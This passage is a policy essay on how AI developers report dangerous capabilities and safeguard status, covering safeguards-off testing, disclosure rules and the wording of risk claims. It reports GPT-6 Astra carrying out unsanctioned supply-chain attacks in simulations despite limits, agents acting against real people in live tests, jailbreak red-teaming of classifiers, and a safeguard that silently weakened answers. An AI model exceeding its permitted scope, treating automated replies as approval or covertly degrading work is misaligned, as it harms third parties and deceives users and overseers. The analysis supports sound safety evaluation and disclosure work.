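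Anthropic judged Mythos 5 "not CB-2", but added that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". One exercise helps explain its concern. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to prove much, and in other tests the model rarely produced original ideas and sometimes carried out plans whose flaws it had already identified. Still, a reader told only "not CB-2" could not distinguish Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed near the threshold, from a model far below it.

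The sentence about well-resourced attackers leaves out how they would get an unsafeguarded model. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic says that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of success, for instance by stealing the weights. It puts the overall risk of a catastrophe from new weapons at "low, but higher than for any previous model".

Other descriptions depend on a comparison that the reader has to look up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, but Opus 5 could still be better at one dangerous task. Companies' own scales are also hard to compare. In June, Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two tiers for hacking risk, and OpenAI later put Astra in its highest category, but readers can't determine from those labels alone which model is better at hacking.

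### Results with safeguards off and on

Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI scored each model before and after mitigations in every category of risk. The score after mitigations determined whether OpenAI could release the model, and a high score before mitigations meant that it had to protect the weights better. The 2025 version replaced the two scores with separate reports on capabilities and safeguards.

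The second score was ambiguous on its own, because a model could score low either by lacking the knowledge or by refusing to answer. The difference matters because a jailbreak could draw out knowledge that a model has but refuses to share.

Testing a model with its safeguards off adds evidence of what it would attempt if nothing intervened. AISI did this with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra by turning off its cyber classifiers. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI asked models to complete a security test and watched whether they attacked targets outside the test's limits. Another AI system simulated everything Astra acted on, so no real computer was at risk.

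A supply chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and sometimes took an automated reply as approval. It still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer.

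These rates reflect a model's behaviour as well as its skill. They don't predict what customers will see, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such attacks. But reporting only results with the safeguards on would hide the difference between the models. Suppose one filter stopped 95% of Astra's attacks and another stopped 76% of Sol's. Both systems would then complete an attack in about 1.5% of runs and look equally safe. If both filters failed, Astra would attack more than four times as often as Sol.

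Results from tests run with safeguards off can mislead in the other direction. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns in its abstract that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". The headline of Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* omits that condition, though the article mentions it. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Nobody can tell from these results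 how much difference those safeguards make without running the same test on the public version.

Even with safeguards off, a test may not capture everything the model can do. AISI called its results a minimum because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. However, the models also had an unintended advantage, because a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than planned, according to the researchers quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. For some of its weapons tests on Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier version without the usual refusal training, but it still showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the tasks.

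Anthropic also reported less about Fable 5 with its safeguards on than it could have. On the Chrome test, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 would perform almost identically to Opus 4.8 and left hacking scores for Fable 5 out of the card. Its launch announcement included a chart of tests in which Fable 5 made no progress, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade the safeguards. A fuller report would have given the model's progress before each flag and in the three attempts that were never flagged.

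Testing without safeguards can be dangerous. In an earlier AISI test with live internet access, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says AISI had switched off Sol's cyber classifiers "to measure underlying capability". Simulating the whole environment, as AISI did in September, avoids this danger but may change the result, because a model may behave differently if it notices the simulation. Developers and testers should still publish both kinds of result and say how they contained the model.

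### What disclosure rules require

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring both. A developer that signs it sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report before putting one of the most advanced models on the market. The report must compare the model's risks when mitigations are in place with its risks when testers draw out its full abilities. It must also describe the limitations of the mitigations, justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines the justification, and at least every six months for its most capable models.

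Developers publish only a summary of this, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts more emphasis on publication. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't have to give results both with and without safeguards. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that claimed to have "removed" a capability it had only blocked might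 break that rule, although a vague phrase such as "strong protections" probably wouldn't.

Medical device makers have long had to describe the risks that remain in their products. Under ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for these devices, a manufacturer should first try to design a hazard out, then add protective measures, and then provide safety information. Residual risk is whatever remains after these steps. Even if the manufacturer judges the overall residual risk acceptable, it must still tell users about any significant residual risks in the documents that come with the device.

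Disclosing a remaining hazard in the product's documents works well for an infusion pump, because the hospital that reads them also looks after the patient. But the customers who read an AI model's system card often aren't the people in danger. A bank that has never used Fable 5 may still want to know what someone else could do with it, so the description has to make sense to people who don't use the model.

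### A short status statement

A statement of about one page could give outsiders most of what they need. It should cover one capability at a time, because a model's safeguards may be strong for weapons but weak for hacking. The examples below are based on what Anthropic and outside testers published about two models, with unknowns marked.

| Field | Opus 4: biological weapons | Fable 5: hacking |
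|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 May 2025 | 31 July 2026 |
| Underlying capability | Raised scores for weapons plans from 25% to 63%; Anthropic had not determined whether it crossed the threshold | Same as Mythos 5, which wrote working Firefox exploits in 88.4% of attempts |
| Accessible to the public | Classifiers block extended help; single facts may get through | Roughly what Opus 4.8 provides |
| Accessible to approved users | Real-time blocking off, monitoring on; number of users unknown | Cyber safeguards lifted in Mythos 5; full list of users unknown |
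| Accessible to staff | Unknown | Unknown |
| Measures and version | ASL-3 classifiers and security; classifier version unknown | Probe and classifier, retrained in June; version unknown |
| Strongest test survived | About 10,000 attempts with known jailbreaks; 99.7% blocked | 1,500 combinations of public techniques; no universal attack found; classifier version tested unknown |
| Known gaps | Narrow jailbreaks; theft by states or sophisticated insiders | In June, AISI got answers to single hacking questions within hours, and some multi-step attacks after about two more days; unknown whether retraining stopped this |
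| Who verified it | Anthropic; outside check of the launch classifiers unknown | Anthropic; FAR.AI; CAISI, with results unpublished |
| Events that reopen it | New capability results; a universal jailbreak; a changed classifier | A universal jailbreak; stolen weights; a changed classifier |

The row for the strongest test leaves out two large tests because neither used the model and safeguards that were released. Testers spent 3,000 hours attacking Anthropic's prototype classifiers, but Opus 4 launched with a later version. The public bounty for Fable 5's cyber safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts and produced no universal jailbreak, but participants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, before the June retraining.

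The row for gaps needs as much care. AISI warned that its results were interim and that the time it took did not measure the safeguards' strength. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, found one approach that let Opus 4.8, with safeguards close to Fable 5's, exploit a flaw in Firefox. The team needed five days to adapt the approach to the launch safeguards. These results are compatible with Anthropic's claim that breaking its safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", but a reader learns much more from them about the effort involved and what the attacker gets.

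Anthropic named only one of the reopening events for Opus 4. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. The other events are suggestions, and Fable 5's biology safeguards show why the statement should include them. Anthropic narrowed those safeguards on 7 August, so a biology statement dated 31 July would have been wrong a week later.

Anthropic keeps a dated list of changes in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within 16 days of release, it had replaced the description of one safeguard and corrected a summary of alignment risk from "low" to "very low". The list could also include version numbers for the classifiers, because outsiders can't otherwise match a test result to the filter now in service.

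### Whether precision helps attackers

A statement like this could help people who want to misuse the model. Attackers can learn from the entry on gaps that persistence may work, and statements from several companies would help them choose the weakest model. In biology, a weapons team could use a detailed list of what a model does badly to work out which experts it still has to recruit.

The developer can avoid most of this by reporting how much effort a bypass took, how much it unlocked and what harm could follow, while keeping the method private. For example, AISI judged Mythos 5 "capable of attacking small enterprise networks with weak security" once it already had access to the network. A small company can see from this that it should strengthen its internal defences, and the description contains no instructions for a criminal. Version numbers, dates and the names of testers are even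 less useful to attackers. If a gap has no fix yet, the developer can tell governments and affected organisations about it first and publish only a general warning.

Vague descriptions also cause problems. After the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to reassess their risks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh, one of the centre's technical leaders, also cautioned that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI had published the conditions behind that caution, including that no security team was responding and that some Windows protections were off. If it had announced only that AI could now defeat strong defences, officials might have had to choose between alarming everyone and waiting.

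Vagueness can also harm users. Fable 5 originally had a safeguard that weakened some answers without telling the user, to avoid helping rival developers build advanced models. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to Fortune (2026), critics thought a tool should either do what the user asked or tell them it wouldn't. An outside evaluator could also have mistaken a weakened answer for the model's best effort. By 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic had replaced the safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model.

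The case for describing capabilities and test conditions precisely is therefore strong, but it is weaker for unrepaired gaps. An attacker can learn by trial and error which requests a public model blocks, while a bank or a health ministry is unlikely to be able to work out what the model could do without its safeguards.

### "Mitigated", "fixed" and "removed"

Calling a capability "removed" is a claim about the model's weights. For Fable 5 the claim would be false, because approved users of Mythos 5 can write exploits with the same weights. If a model had no unrestricted version, outsiders would find the claim harder to disprove, which is a good reason to require retraining tests before a developer uses the word.

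A particular jailbreak can be called "fixed" if it no longer works on the current version of the model. OpenAI checks for this by retesting Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Calling the model's hacking skill "fixed" would suggest that OpenAI had corrected a mistake, when the model still has the skill and OpenAI may want to keep it for defenders to use.

"Mitigated" fits better because it means that harm has become less likely or less severe, though its source may remain, as with a VEX label of "affected" with a mitigation listed. But the word doesn't show how much the risk has fallen, since it covers a filter that stops one attack in ten as well as one that stops 999 in a thousand. The developer therefore also has to state who can access what, which measure controls that access, and as of what date. For example, the developer could write, "On 31 July 2026, classifiers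 limited the public's access to Fable 5's hacking capability. The model retained that capability, and approved users could reach it through Mythos 5."
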